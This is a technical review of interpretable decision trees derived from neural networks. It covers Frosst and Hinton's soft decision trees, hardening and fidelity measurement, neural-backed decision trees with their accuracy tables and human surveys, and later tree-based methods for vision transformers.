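Each inner node $i$ has a weight for every feature, $w_i$, and a constant, $b_i$. Frosst and Hinton call the set of weights a filter. When the input is an image, there is one weight per pixel, so the filter can be drawn as a picture of the same size. The node adds up the weighted features and passes the sum through the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability. The input goes right with probability

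$$p_i(x) = \sigma(\beta(x \cdot w_i + b_i))$$

and left with probability $1 - p_i(x)$. The number $\beta$, called the inverse temperature, controls how sharp the decision is. A weighted sum of 0.4 gives a probability of 0.60 when $\beta$ is 1 and 0.98 when $\beta$ is 10. As $\beta$ grows, the node approaches the hard test of an oblique tree.

An input therefore reaches every leaf $\ell$ with some path probability $P^\ell$, the product of the branch probabilities on the way from the root. Each leaf holds a learned distribution $Q^\ell$ over the classes, which is the same for every input. A tree with eight levels of tests has 255 filters and 256 leaf distributions.

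### Soft targets, the loss and the balance penalty

The label of a handwritten 3 gives only the class. A network's output for the same image might be 99% for 3, 0.9% for 8 and 0.1% for 5, which also shows that this 3 looks more like an 8 than a 5. Distillation often enlarges the small probabilities by dividing the network's logits by a temperature. At a temperature of 2, the three figures become about 89%, 8% and 3%. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) describes the benefit of these soft targets as relative information about all the classes.

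The extra information helps most at the lower nodes of a deep tree, where few examples are available. TREPAN addresses this shortage by generating more inputs. Frosst and Hinton also mention generating inputs, but their method can work with the existing ones by giving each a more informative target. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they combined the true labels with the network's predictions.

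Their paper prints the loss for an input $x$ with target distribution $T$ as

$$L(x) = -\log\left(\sum_\ell P^\ell(x) \sum_k T_k \log Q^\ell_k\right)$$

where $k$ runs over the classes. This cannot be right. No probability exceeds 1, so $\log Q^\ell_k$ is never positive, and neither is the sum in the brackets. The outer logarithm is therefore undefined. In words, the paper describes the cross-entropy between each leaf and the target, weighted by path probability, and an implementation can minimise exactly that by dropping the outer logarithm:

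$$L(x) = -\sum_\ell P^\ell(x) \sum_k T_k \log Q^\ell_k$$

Some later implementations average the leaves' predictions first and compute the cross-entropy of the average. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (Moayyedi and Yang, 2026) and *Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data* (Bertsimas, Everest and colleagues, 2024) both do this. This averaged loss and the path-weighted loss favor different trees. Suppose the target is 50% for each of two classes, and the input reaches two leaves with equal probability. One leaf gives 90% to the first class and the other gives 90% to the second. Their average matches the target exactly, so the averaged loss is 0.69, the lowest possible value for this target. The path-weighted loss is 1.20, because neither leaf is close to the target by itself. The path-weighted loss is the better choice if the finished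 tree will use a single leaf for each prediction.

Training can stall when a node sends almost everything the same way. The slope of the sigmoid is 0.25 where the probability is 0.5 but only about 0.01 where it is 0.99, so gradient descent hardly moves such a node. Frosst and Hinton add a penalty for unbalanced nodes. For each inner node they compute $\alpha_i$, the average probability of going right, with each input weighted by its probability $P^i(x)$ of reaching the node:

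$$\alpha_i = \frac{\sum_x P^i(x)\,p_i(x)}{\sum_x P^i(x)}, \qquad C = -\lambda \sum_i \left[\tfrac{1}{2}\log \alpha_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-\alpha_i)\right]$$

The term in brackets contributes 0.69 to the penalty when $\alpha_i$ is 0.5 and 2.31 when it is 0.99, before multiplication by the strength $\lambda$. An even split is a sensible aim near the root, but a node near the bottom may only have to separate two classes, one much more common than the other, and forcing it to split evenly would do harm. Frosst and Hinton therefore halve the penalty's strength at each level down. They also average $\alpha_i$ over more batches of training data at deeper nodes, because fewer inputs from each batch reach them. Test accuracy was much better with both adjustments.

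However, a node that sends every input half left and half right also has an $\alpha_i$ of 0.5, so it gets the lowest possible penalty without separating the inputs.

### Answering from one leaf or from all of them

A soft tree can output the distribution at its most probable leaf, or the average of all the leaf distributions weighted by their path probabilities. Frosst and Hinton found that averaging was marginally more accurate, but they chose the single leaf because explaining its answer requires only the filters on one path, while explaining the average requires every filter in the tree.

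The path to that leaf can be misleading as an explanation, because it can include a branch that was the less probable one at its node. Suppose a tree has two levels of tests, and the root sends an input right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4. The node on the right splits 0.5/0.5, so each of its leaves has a path probability of 0.30. The node on the left splits 0.9/0.1, which gives its leaves path probabilities of 0.36 and 0.04. The most probable leaf is therefore on the left, and someone who reads its path as a list of decisions will see "left" at the root, although the root's filter gives the right branch a higher probability.

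The choice of method can also change the predicted class. Suppose the leaf with probability 0.36 gives 90% to class A and the other three leaves give 90% to class B. The most probable leaf predicts A. The average gives A only $0.36 \times 0.9 + 0.64 \times 0.1 = 0.388$, so it predicts B. A hard tree would follow the more probable branch at each node, turn right at the root, and also predict B.

If one leaf has more than half of the total probability, every branch on its path must have a probability above 0.5, so following the likelier branch at each node leads to that leaf. It is harder for a leaf to exceed half in a deeper tree. If a path has eight branches with a probability of 0.9 each, its leaf has a probability of only 0.43. For the leaf to have 0.95, the eight branches would have to average more than 0.99.

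### How much the network's targets helped

Frosst and Hinton tested the method on three datasets. MNIST images have 784 pixels and ten classes. Connect4 contains positions from the board game, and the task is to predict whether the first player wins, loses or draws. Letter contains numerical measurements of printed capital letters. The MNIST network had two convolutional layers (which apply the same small filter across an image) and a fully connected layer. They do not name the activation function, but the method, like TREPAN, works with any.

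| Dataset | Levels of tests | Tree from labels | Tree from network's targets | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect4 | 8 | 78.63% | 80.60% | not reported |
| Letter | 9 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% (several networks combined) |

Training on the network's predictions raised the tree's accuracy by two or three points in every case. This closed about half of the gap between the tree and the network on MNIST, but only a sixth on Letter. The Letter tree had up to 512 leaves for 26 classes and still made more than four times as many errors as the network, so better targets alone are evidently not enough for that task.

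All of these figures are accuracies, and Frosst and Hinton do not report fidelity. On MNIST, the error rates of 3.24% for the distilled tree and 0.79% for the network mean that the tree's fidelity was between 95.97% (if the two never erred on the same image) and 97.55% (if the tree repeated all the network's errors). The same calculation for the tree trained on labels gives 93.66% to 95.24%. These ranges do not overlap, so the distilled tree must have matched the network more often. On Letter, the distilled tree's fidelity was between 76.9% and 85.1%, so it disagreed with the network on at least one letter in seven.

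A public reimplementation, *distill nn tree*, repeated the MNIST experiment with only four levels of tests. The tree reached 80.88% accuracy when trained on labels and 90.71% when trained with soft targets, compared with 99.29% for the network, so soft targets again closed about half of the gap. The smaller tree had only 16 leaves for ten digits, and even with soft targets it made nearly three times as many errors as Frosst and Hinton's. Its developer did not search thoroughly for the best settings.

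### Whether a person can read the filters

In an eight-level tree, the explanation for one digit consists of 8 filters of 784 weights each, or 6,272 in total. Explaining the averaged answer would take all 255 filters, or 199,920 weights. No one can read that many numbers, so the tree is readable only if people can understand a filter as a picture.

Frosst and Hinton argue that the filters in a soft decision tree can be interpreted because each one acts directly on the input. A reader can understand one filter without first decoding another, whereas a unit in a late layer of a deep network responds to combinations of earlier units, so its meaning depends on theirs. Their example is a node in a four-level MNIST tree where only 3 and 8 are left to separate. Its filter responds to two areas on the left, where extra strokes would close the open ends of a 3 and make it an 8. In the Connect4 tree,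 the first filter distinguishes games with pieces at the edges of the board from games with pieces in the centre. Frosst and Hinton conclude that these are two distinct types of game that progress differently enough to make the split useful.

The 3-or-8 filter is a convincing explanation but an easy case, because its node only has to separate two similar classes. Nodes near the root must separate all ten digits, and they lie on many more paths. Bertsimas and colleagues plotted the filters of a six-level MNIST tree and found that those near the root had no specific shape, with weights that seemed to concentrate on a ring-like area. Deeper filters had more meaningful structure. If this is typical, every explanation starts with the filters that are hardest to interpret.

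Another problem is that the published filters are selected. Bertsimas and colleagues also trained a tree to classify photographs of faces as male or female. They inspected its 31 inner nodes and present six whose weights form meaningful shapes, some around the eyes and others around the nose and mouth. An explanation of a particular photograph has to use the nodes on its path, which may not be among the six. Neither Bertsimas and colleagues nor Frosst and Hinton tested whether people could use the filters to predict a tree's answers. Bastani and colleagues did run such a test with their extracted trees.

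Drawing a filter as an image does not help with tabular data, where neighbouring features have no spatial relation. A common solution is to display only the largest weights, as Shamir's *Soft Decision Tree classifier* (2025) does in a PyTorch implementation of Frosst and Hinton's model. However, the small weights can together still determine the outcome. If a filter has three weights of 1 and 781 weights of 0.01, and every feature equals 1, the three displayed weights contribute 3 to the sum and the hidden ones contribute 7.81.

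A soft tree may be hard to read even when the problem has very few features. Moayyedi and Yang trained one with 63 inner nodes and 445 total parameters on a problem with two features, and they judged that it offered little or no interpretability.

Comparing a soft tree with logistic regression can help show whether the tree is needed. Shamir trained trees with a maximum depth of three on the labels of seven clinical datasets and compared the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The soft trees averaged 0.87 and ordinary trees of the same maximum depth 0.83. Logistic regression, which uses a single filter (one weighted sum), averaged 0.88. The soft trees did better than logistic regression on most of Shamir's simulated datasets, which had between 50 and 500 features.

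### Concentrating each input on fewer leaves

A single-leaf explanation is accurate only to the extent that the prediction comes from that leaf. Bertsimas and colleagues found that encouraging balanced use of the leaves made these explanations less accurate, because each input then tended to spread over several leaves. To counteract this, they added a sample penalty, which falls as an input's path probabilities move away from a uniform distribution over the leaves. To use its leaves evenly and keep this penalty low, a tree must send different inputs to different leaves.

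They tested the penalty on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each inner node contained a small convolutional network with a ReLU layer, and the trees learned from labels without a teacher. The researchers counted the images for which a few leaves had at least half of the total path probability:

| Leaves in the tree | Leaves counted | Images without penalty | Images with penalty | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
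|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | top 5 | 10.3% | 85.2% | 58.62% | 60.58% |
| 64 | top 15 | 6.8% | 85.6% | 65.47% | 65.77% |
| 256 | top 50 | 44.1% | 82.5% | 67.54% | 66.14% |

In the two smaller trees, the penalty concentrated the predictions without reducing accuracy. Still, needing five leaves to account for half of a prediction is far from needing one leaf for nearly all of it, and reading 50 paths to understand half of a prediction is impractical. The penalty also made the tests more varied. On hospital data, the nodes of a tree trained without it tended to have similar tests, so the tree resembled an ensemble of nearly identical classifiers.

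Bertsimas and colleagues also report higher accuracy on MNIST than Frosst and Hinton, without using distillation. Their trees with ordinary filters averaged 97.64% with four levels and 98.27% with eight. But each leaf contains a linear model of the whole image instead of a fixed distribution. With 784 pixels and ten classes, this adds 7,840 weights per leaf, more than the total in all the filters along one path of Frosst and Hinton's tree. The comparison suggests that the fixed leaves, and not just the training targets, limited the accuracy of Frosst and Hinton's trees.

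### Turning a soft tree into a hard one

A more radical way to get a single path is to harden the tree. Moayyedi and Yang replace each sigmoid with a yes/no test that uses the same weights, and each leaf's distribution with its most likely class, which gives an oblique tree. They measured the effect of hardening on 64-leaf trees trained on labels, using 10,000 artificial points with two features and four classes. The temperature in their formula is the inverse of $\beta$, so a low temperature means sharp decisions.

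| Temperature during training | Soft tree accuracy | Hard tree accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| fixed at 100 | 46.90% | 27.05% |
| fixed at 1 | 90.35% | 83.10% |
| fixed at 0.01 | 77.55% | 76.05% |
| lowered from 100 to 0.01 | 80.70% | 80.65% |
| lowered from 1 to 0.01 | 91.85% | 91.80% |

At a temperature of 1, hardening the tree lowered its accuracy by more than seven points, because the soft tree had learned to rely on mixtures of leaves. Training at 0.01 from the start nearly removed this loss but produced a worse tree, since sharp sigmoids have almost no slope to learn from. Lowering the temperature gradually from 1 avoided both problems. A small neural network reached 97.80% on the same task, so most of the remaining gap between the tree and the network did not come from hardening.

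A hard tree is also easier to shrink. Moayyedi and Yang penalize large weights, which pushes many of them towards zero, and remove nodes whose weights are all close to zero. They then use linear programming to find and remove branches that no input can reach. For example, no input can satisfy both $x_1 + x_2 > 5$ and $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$, so a branch that requires both can be removed. This step removed many nodes even when none of the weights were close to zero.

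Some methods also convert each node to a test of one feature. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) trains a soft tree to match a control network's estimates of how good each action is, then keeps only the feature with the largest weight at each node. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024) also reduces nodes to single features, on the grounds that soft nodes are difficult to interpret. The result is an ordinary axis-aligned tree, but if a node's two main weights are 0.50 and 0.45, the conversion discards a feature weighted almost as heavily as the one it keeps.

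*From Soft Trees to Hard Trees* (2021) reports that hardening works well in practice for classification. One reason is that small changes in the probabilities often don't change the top class. Hardening is riskier in control tasks, because each action affects which situations the controller meets next, and errors can build up. The hardening experiments in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) included CartPole, where a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. The soft tree scored 500 and its hardened version scored 128. An ordinary tree of depth 5, distilled from a neural network that also scored 500, scored 446.

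The alternative is to train with hard tests from the beginning. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) does this with the straight-through operator. The tree rounds each branch probability to 0 or 1 when it computes an output, but training ignores the rounding when it computes the gradient. The gradient is therefore only approximate, but the trained tree is already hard, so no accuracy is lost in conversion. The 2024 reinforcement-learning paper also optimises a hard tree directly, and its tree scored 500 on CartPole both in training and in use. On a harder lunar-landing task it scored −57, better than the hardened soft tree (−221) and the distilled trees (−197 and −150), but far below the neural network's 241.

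### Measuring the match with the teacher

Recent work on distilled trees sometimes measures agreement directly. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) distils a solver's strategy, which chooses at random among actions with set probabilities, into soft and hard trees. It measures the distance between the solver and a tree by adding up the absolute differences between their action probabilities. If the solver gives two actions probabilities of 70% and 30% and the tree gives them 60% and 40%, the distance is 0.2. A fidelity measure that only checks whether both prefer the same action would count this as a perfect match.

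Among the student models given the same task and the same 156 summary features, the trees matched the solver substantially more closely than a plain neural network did. The final hard tree uses only five features at each node and matched the solver less closely than the soft trees, because it lost many small corrections. This tradeoff is deliberate. The five features shown are the only ones the node uses, so the explanation is complete, unlike a list of the largest weights in a dense filter.

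For comparison, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, distilled a control network into an ordinary tree with 100 leaves and a depth of 18. The tree chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test situations, and agreement rose to 99.9% when they counted a match within the top three actions. A random forest of 100 much larger trees chose the preferred action in only 63.3%. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the forest did worse because the training targets were random samples of the network's actions, and it blended these inconsistent labels while the smaller tree settled on the most common ones.

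Students rarely agree perfectly with their teachers, even when both have the same architecture. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) trained such students, which could in principle have copied their teachers exactly, but the students' agreement with them on test data was always below 100%. Students that agreed more with the teacher also tended to gain more from distillation.

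## Neural-backed decision trees: a tree over the network's last layer

A tree that tests raw pixels has to learn to recognize features such as wheels and ears from scratch. Even with a small convolutional network in every node, the soft trees of Bertsimas and colleagues classified only about two thirds of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, while good networks exceed 95%. In *NBDT* (2020), Alvin Wan and colleagues avoid this problem with a neural-backed decision tree, which keeps every layer of an image classifier except the last and replaces that layer with a tree that has one leaf for each class.

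### Building the tree from the class weights

The layers before the last, called the backbone, turn an image into a feature vector $x$, which has 512 entries in ResNet18, a widely used ReLU network. The last layer holds one weight vector $w_k$ for each class $k$ and computes the class's logit as the inner product $z_k = \langle w_k, x \rangle$. The network predicts the class with the highest logit. Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020) point out in *Making decision trees accurate again* that this layer is already a trivial tree, with a single root and one branch per class. An NBDT adds levels between the root and the classes.

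The network's last-layer weights determine which classes are grouped together. If two classes have weight vectors that point in similar directions, they get similar logits on most images. The method scales every class's weight vector to length one and applies agglomerative clustering, which starts with each class in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until only one is left. The merges form a binary tree called the induced hierarchy. With $K$ classes, the tree has $K - 1$ inner nodes, which is 9 for CIFAR-10 and 999 for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

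Each leaf keeps the weight vector of its class. Each inner node $i$ gets the average of the vectors of the classes below it, a set written $L(i)$:

$$n_i = \frac{1}{|L(i)|} \sum_{k \in L(i)} w_k$$

The inner product of $x$ with an average of vectors is the average of the inner products, so a node's score is the mean logit of its classes. The tree therefore adds no weights to the network, and its prediction depends only on the logits and the hierarchy.

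### Following one branch or weighing them all

In hard inference, an input at node $i$ moves to the child with the highest score, and this repeats until it reaches a leaf:

$$j^* = \arg\max_{j \in C(i)} \langle n_j, x \rangle$$

Here $C(i)$ is the set of children of node $i$. Soft inference turns the children's scores into probabilities and multiplies them along the path $P_k$ from the root to each class, much as in Frosst and Hinton's soft trees:

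$$p(j \mid i) = \frac{e^{\langle n_j, x \rangle}}{\sum_{m \in C(i)} e^{\langle n_m, x \rangle}}, \qquad p(k) = \prod_{i \in P_k} p(C_k(i) \mid i), \qquad \hat{k} = \arg\max_k p(k)$$

where $C_k(i)$ is the child of node $i$ that lies on the path to class $k$. Every leaf stands for a single class, so the most probable leaf is also the most probable class, which is not true of Frosst and Hinton's trees.

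In a four-class example, the weight vectors are cat (1, 0), dog (0.8, 0.6), car (−0.6, 0.8) and truck (−1, 0). Clustering first joins cat with dog, then car with truck. Averaging each pair gives (0.9, 0.3) for the animal node and (−0.8, 0.4) for the vehicle node. If the backbone turns an image into the feature vector (0.1, 1), the logits are 0.10 for cat, 0.68 for dog, 0.74 for car and −0.10 for truck, so the flat layer predicts car.

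The hard tree compares 0.39 for animals with 0.32 for vehicles, takes the animal branch, and ends at dog. The soft tree gives animals a probability of 0.5175 and dog a probability of 0.6411 within that group, so dog gets $0.5175 \times 0.6411 = 0.332$. Car gets $0.4825 \times 0.6985 = 0.337$, so the soft tree predicts car. The trees disagree on the same logits because truck's low score reduces the hard tree's score for vehicles, and the hard tree cannot return to that branch after choosing animals.

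The soft tree can show the same effect. If truck's logit fell from −0.10 to −0.30, the flat layer would still score car above dog by the same margin, but the soft tree would rank dog (0.348) above car (0.338), because evidence against truck also counts against car in the tree. A class is most at risk when its own logit is high and those of its neighbours in the tree are low, which can happen when the hierarchy puts it in the wrong group.

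### Training the network to suit its tree

Ordinary training pushes the correct class's logit above the others, but nothing in it requires the average of the animal vectors to separate animals from vehicles. The researchers therefore train the network with an extra term, the tree supervision loss. With CE for cross-entropy and $y$ for the true class, the total at training step $t$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta_t \, \mathrm{CE}(p_{\text{flat}}, y) + \omega_t \, \mathrm{CE}(p_{\text{tree}}, y)$$

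where $p_{\text{flat}}$ comes from the ordinary last layer and $p_{\text{tree}}$ from soft inference. The weight $\omega_t$ starts at zero and grows steadily while $\beta_t$ shrinks, because the tree term slows learning early on, when the class vectors are still close to meaningless. Where the researchers could reproduce the original network's accuracy, they trained again from scratch with this loss. Elsewhere they fine-tuned the existing network.

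The tree term equals the sum of the cross-entropies at the nodes on the way to the true class, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. In the example, if the image shows a car, the term is $-\log 0.337 = 1.09$. Of this, 0.73 comes from the root's uncertain prediction about vehicles and 0.36 from the choice between car and truck. The root is on every path, so it is trained on every image, while a node near the bottom is trained only on images of the few classes below it.

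Tree regularization also trains a network so that a tree suits it, but it does so by penalising the average path length of a separate tree fitted to the network. With both methods, the resulting explanation describes the retrained network and may not apply to the original one.

### How accurate the trees are

The main results use soft inference. ResNet18 and WideResNet, a wider relative, are both ReLU networks. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs.

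| Backbone | Dataset | Original network | NBDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 94.97% | 94.82% |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-100 | 75.92% | 77.09% |
| ResNet18 | TinyImageNet | 64.13% | 64.23% |
| WideResNet | CIFAR-10 | 97.62% | 97.55% |
| WideResNet | CIFAR-100 | 82.09% | 82.97% |
| WideResNet | TinyImageNet | 67.65% | 67.72% |
| EfficientNet | ImageNet | 77.23% | 76.60% |

On this evidence, using the tree barely reduces accuracy. The gains on TinyImageNet are too small to mean much, and another table in the same paper lists 63.77% for the ResNet18 tree, which would turn its gain into a small loss. The gains on CIFAR-100 are larger, but they come at least partly from training with the tree supervision loss. Networks trained with that loss but using the ordinary flat layer gained between 0.8 and 2.4 points on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The largest gain was for ResNet18 on TinyImageNet,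 where the tree was about two points less accurate than the flat layer of a network trained in the same way.

Wan, Dunlap and colleagues stress that their ImageNet tree beat the best earlier tree-based method by about 14 points, but most of this lead comes from the backbone. The earlier method reached 61.29% with AlexNet, a network from 2012, and an NBDT built on the newer ResNet18 reached about the same accuracy, 61.26%.

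The ablations, in which the researchers changed one ingredient at a time, say more about what makes the method work. All of them used ResNet18:

| Variant | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 94.82% | 77.09% | 64.23% |
| Hierarchy from WordNet | 94.37% | 74.08% | 60.26% |
| Tree grown on the features by information gain | 93.97% | 64.45% | 52.09% |
| Oblique tree grown on the features | 94.33% | 38.67% | 15.63% |
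| Constant weight on the tree term | 94.76% | 74.92% | 62.74% |
| Hierarchical softmax | 93.97% | 74.09% | 61.12% |
| No tree term | 94.38% | 61.93% | 45.51% |

On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, every variant scores within a point of the full method because the dataset is too easy to tell them apart. This matters because most of the published examples and all of the human studies use CIFAR-10. With 200 classes, the differences are large. Trees grown greedily on the network's features do badly, even though they use the same kind of feature vector as the flat layer. A hierarchy from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by meaning, does better but still does worse than the induced hierarchy. The researchers attribute this to WordNet grouping things by concept while the network groups them by appearance. WordNet places a bird with a cat because both are animals, but photographs of birds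 often look more like photographs of planes, since both tend to have sky in the background.

Hierarchical softmax, an older way to train a classifier over a tree of classes, also sums cross-entropies along a path. The constant-weight loss must therefore get its advantage of one or two points over hierarchical softmax from something else, perhaps the flat term or the way inner nodes get their vectors.

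The last row reports results for a tree placed on a network without special training, which is the case that matters most to someone who wants to understand an existing network. On TinyImageNet, accuracy falls from 64.13% to 45.51%, so the tree and the flat layer must disagree on at least 18.6% of images. On CIFAR-100 they disagree on at least 14%. These trees are poor surrogates even though they use the network's own features and class vectors.

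*NBDT* reports the retrained trees' accuracy but not their fidelity, which is how often they agree with the original network. Given the two models' accuracies on CIFAR-100, the ResNet18 tree could agree with the original network on anywhere from 53% to 98.8% of images. That uncertainty doesn't matter if the tree replaces the network, as the researchers intend, but the range is far too wide for using the tree to explain a network that stays in use. The researchers' code package on PyPI includes scripts that rerun the main CIFAR and TinyImageNet experiments, but not the ablations.

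### Giving the nodes names

The inner nodes of the induced hierarchy have no labels and are identified only by the classes below them. The names in the published diagrams ("animal", "carnivore") are guesses that the researchers add afterwards. For each node, they choose the most specific WordNet concept that all the classes below it share. For cat and dog, this gives "mammal" in one of their examples and "carnivore" in another.

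The procedure depends on a hierarchy whose groups can be described in words. Wan, Dunlap and colleagues show a tree from ResNet10 in which cat, frog and airplane share a branch. The most specific noun that covers all three is something like "object", which is too general to explain the grouping. A tree from WideResNet, a larger and more accurate network, separates animals cleanly from vehicles on the same data. They conclude that a more accurate network gives a more interpretable tree, though two hierarchies are weak evidence for a general rule. They found a WordNet name for every node on CIFAR-10, but for only some of the 999 nodes on ImageNet. WordNet also has few concepts for shared visual properties. The network may well group a pencil and a wire because both are long and thin, but no ordinary category of objects covers just those two.

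The names given to nodes can be tested. Someone proposes a meaning for a node, such as "animal or vehicle". They then collect images of classes that the network never saw in training but that clearly belong on one side, such as elephants, and run them through the node. The name's accuracy is the share of images that go to the expected side. If it is low, they try another name.

In a ResNet18 tree trained on CIFAR-10, the "animal or vehicle" node sent 74.79% of the TinyImageNet photographs it was tested on to the expected side. The ordinary network predicted a class on the correct side 66.08% of the time. At the "carnivore or ungulate" node (ungulates are hoofed animals), the figures were 67.78% and 51.37%. This larger gap is harder to interpret, because the node has only two options, while the ordinary network can also be wrong by predicting a class on neither side, such as "frog". The first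 comparison is fairer, since every CIFAR-10 class is an animal or a vehicle.

So the name "animal or vehicle" is wrong for one unfamiliar photograph in four, compared with two in four for random guessing. This shows that the node responds to something connected with being an animal, but not what that is. Wan, Dunlap and colleagues found that the decisions depend on context, shape and colour as well as on the type of object. If the node mainly distinguished grass from tarmac, it would still send elephants to the animal side, and the name would seem correct. A better test would include animals on roads and vehicles in fields.

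A high probability at a node, such as "Animal (99%)", means only that the image scores much higher on the animal classes than on the vehicle classes. The tree has no branch for "neither", so even a photograph of a chair has to go to one side.

### What people did with the explanations

The researchers call a model interpretable if a person can tell when it has made a sizeable mistake. On this basis, they ran three surveys comparing the tree's explanations with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected a prediction.

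In the first survey, people saw explanations for three images, one of which the model had misclassified, and had to identify that one. They did not see the final prediction. They found the mistake in 87 of 600 responses when given saliency maps and class probabilities, and in 237 of 600 when given the tree's sequence of decisions without the last step. The paper describes this as nearly three times better, but random guessing would be right about 200 times in 600. The tree's explanations therefore raised the success rate from the 33% expected by chance to 39.5%, and most of the threefold difference arises because people with saliency maps did far worse than chance. The maps may have looked most convincing on the misclassified image, or something in the survey may have steered people away from it.

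The researchers point out that about 37% of the tree's mistakes happen at the final choice between two leaves, which the survey hid from participants. If the survey images had the same share of these mistakes, and participants could only guess at them, they must have found about 43% of the others.

The second survey used photographs so blurred that people could name the object in only 163 of 600 responses. Other participants saw the blurred photographs with two predictions, one from the network with a saliency map and one from the tree with its path. The predictions always differed. Each model was right on 30% of the images, and both were wrong on the remaining 40%. These participants answered correctly in 255 of 600 responses, following the tree in 312 and the network in 167. The result does show greater trust in the tree, as the researchers conclude, but the extra trust was unwarranted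 because the two models were right equally often.

The third survey used images where the tree and the network gave the same answer. People saw only the explanations and chose which of two "experts" they trusted more. Of the 374 people who expressed a preference, 65.9% chose the tree. The share was higher on misclassified images, at 73.5%, even though a good explanation of a wrong answer ought to make people suspicious.

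None of the surveys asked people to predict what the tree would do with a new image, which is the most direct test of whether they understood it. There is better evidence that the tree can help someone cleaning a dataset find doubtful labels. The researchers looked for ImageNet photographs on which most of the tree's decisions were confident but a few were close to even. The highest-scoring photographs contained several objects, any of which could have supplied the label. The photographs on which the flat network was least certain did not show this pattern.

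### A tree over features nobody has explained

At a node with two children, the hard tree goes left when $\langle n_{\text{left}} - n_{\text{right}}, x \rangle$ is positive. This is a single oblique test on the 512 features that the backbone computes. The features have no names, and the backbone, which contains nearly all of the network's weights and performs nearly all of its computation, is as opaque as before. Within one activation region of a ReLU network, the features are affine functions of the pixels, so the node is also an oblique test on pixels, but this test changes from one region to the next. A box labelled "animal or vehicle" in a diagram therefore stands for an enormous number of pixel tests that the tree does not list.

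An NBDT shows the order in which the model narrows down the classes, but not how pixels lead to any of those decisions. Because all its scores are averages of logits, the tree adds no information about an image beyond what the flat layer's logits already contain. The trees in the earlier sections have the opposite weakness. A filter in Frosst and Hinton's MNIST tree may be hard to read, but it fully specifies what its node does with the image.

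Wan, Dunlap and colleagues say openly that they want the tree to be readable at a high level and to leave the "low-level decisions" to the network. They argue that this is useful because a person can check or challenge each intermediate decision, which a bare prediction does not allow. They consider the path most informative for objects the model has never seen. CIFAR-10 has no zebra class, so a tree trained on it must give the wrong final answer for a zebra, but in their example the tree correctly placed one among the animals and then among the ungulates. With a bare answer of "horse", the user would have to work that out. This is only one picture, though, and the tests on unseen classes above are a better guide to how often such a path can be relied on.

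The same group soon tried to close the gap in *SegNBDT* (Wan, Ho and colleagues, 2020), a paper on segmentation, the task of assigning a class to each pixel. They write that NBDTs "do not ground decision rules in the input" and offer only hypothesized rules. For example, a node that separates cars from people might detect cars and choose "person" when it finds none, or detect people and choose "car" when it finds none. The diagram is the same in both cases.

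They add saliency methods to the tree. For each node, they compute which pixels most affected its decision, then measure how much those pixels overlap with each labelled type of object, adjusting for area because roads cover more of a street scene than traffic signs do. The node responds to the group of objects with the largest relative overlap. To find which part of an object matters, they remove one part at a time, such as the wheels, and measure how much worse the node performs. They remove a part by shuffling its pixels, because when they painted it black, the network could still recognise a wheel from the shape of the hole. The resulting rules, such as "wheel" and "long vehicle", describe something visible.

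These trees were less accurate than the networks they came from, by 2.1 points on the Cityscapes street scenes (79.01% against 81.12%) and by 3.4 and 3.7 points on two other datasets. When the researchers compared hard and soft inference on a smaller network, hard inference was only slightly less accurate (67.33% against 67.53%). The visual rules are also estimates. A saliency map shows where a node is sensitive, but inferring from it that the node detects wheels is again a guess that needs testing.

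### Later work on trees and vision transformers

*A Survey of Neural Trees* (Li et al., 2022) separates neural decision trees that contain a hierarchy of classes, such as NBDTs, from those whose leaves can hold any prediction, such as Frosst and Hinton's. In a class hierarchy, each branch has a set of classes that a person can look up. Without one, the same class can appear at many leaves, and a branch may have no obvious meaning.

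The method needs only a last layer with one weight vector per class. Vision transformers usually have one, so the method could be applied to them too, but researchers have mostly used other ways to combine them with trees. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) lists ViT-NeT, which attaches a tree-shaped decoder to a vision transformer, and ViTree, which sends each image down a single path so that a reader can follow the classification step by step.

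*Cluster Paths* (2025) examines the earlier layers, which an NBDT does not explain, by following an image through several layers of a vision transformer. The procedure ran 150,000 ImageNet photographs through the model, recorded the internal activations at three depths and at the final output, and sorted each set into clusters, 20 at each depth and 100 at the output. An image's path is its sequence of cluster numbers, which starts near the input rather than at the last layer. The resulting explanation is more complex, with 800,000 possible paths. A cluster number also has no meaning until someone looks at the images that share it, so the problem of naming nodes returns at every layer.

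*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) redesigns the transformer instead of using a tree. The vector it uses for classification splits into a separate contribution from each patch. Unlike an NBDT, the redesigned transformer shows which parts of the picture supported the answer, but it doesn't provide a sequence of decisions.

Another way to make the tests readable is to write them in words before the model sees an image. Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues (2026) tried this in *MYOPIA* with three vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. For each of four datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, a language model drafted a decision tree and people refined it. The vision-language model then answered one question at a time from the root to a leaf. In all 12 combinations of dataset and model, this was less accurate than asking for the class directly. Newer models may do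 better, since those tested, including GPT-4o, are now well behind the best available.

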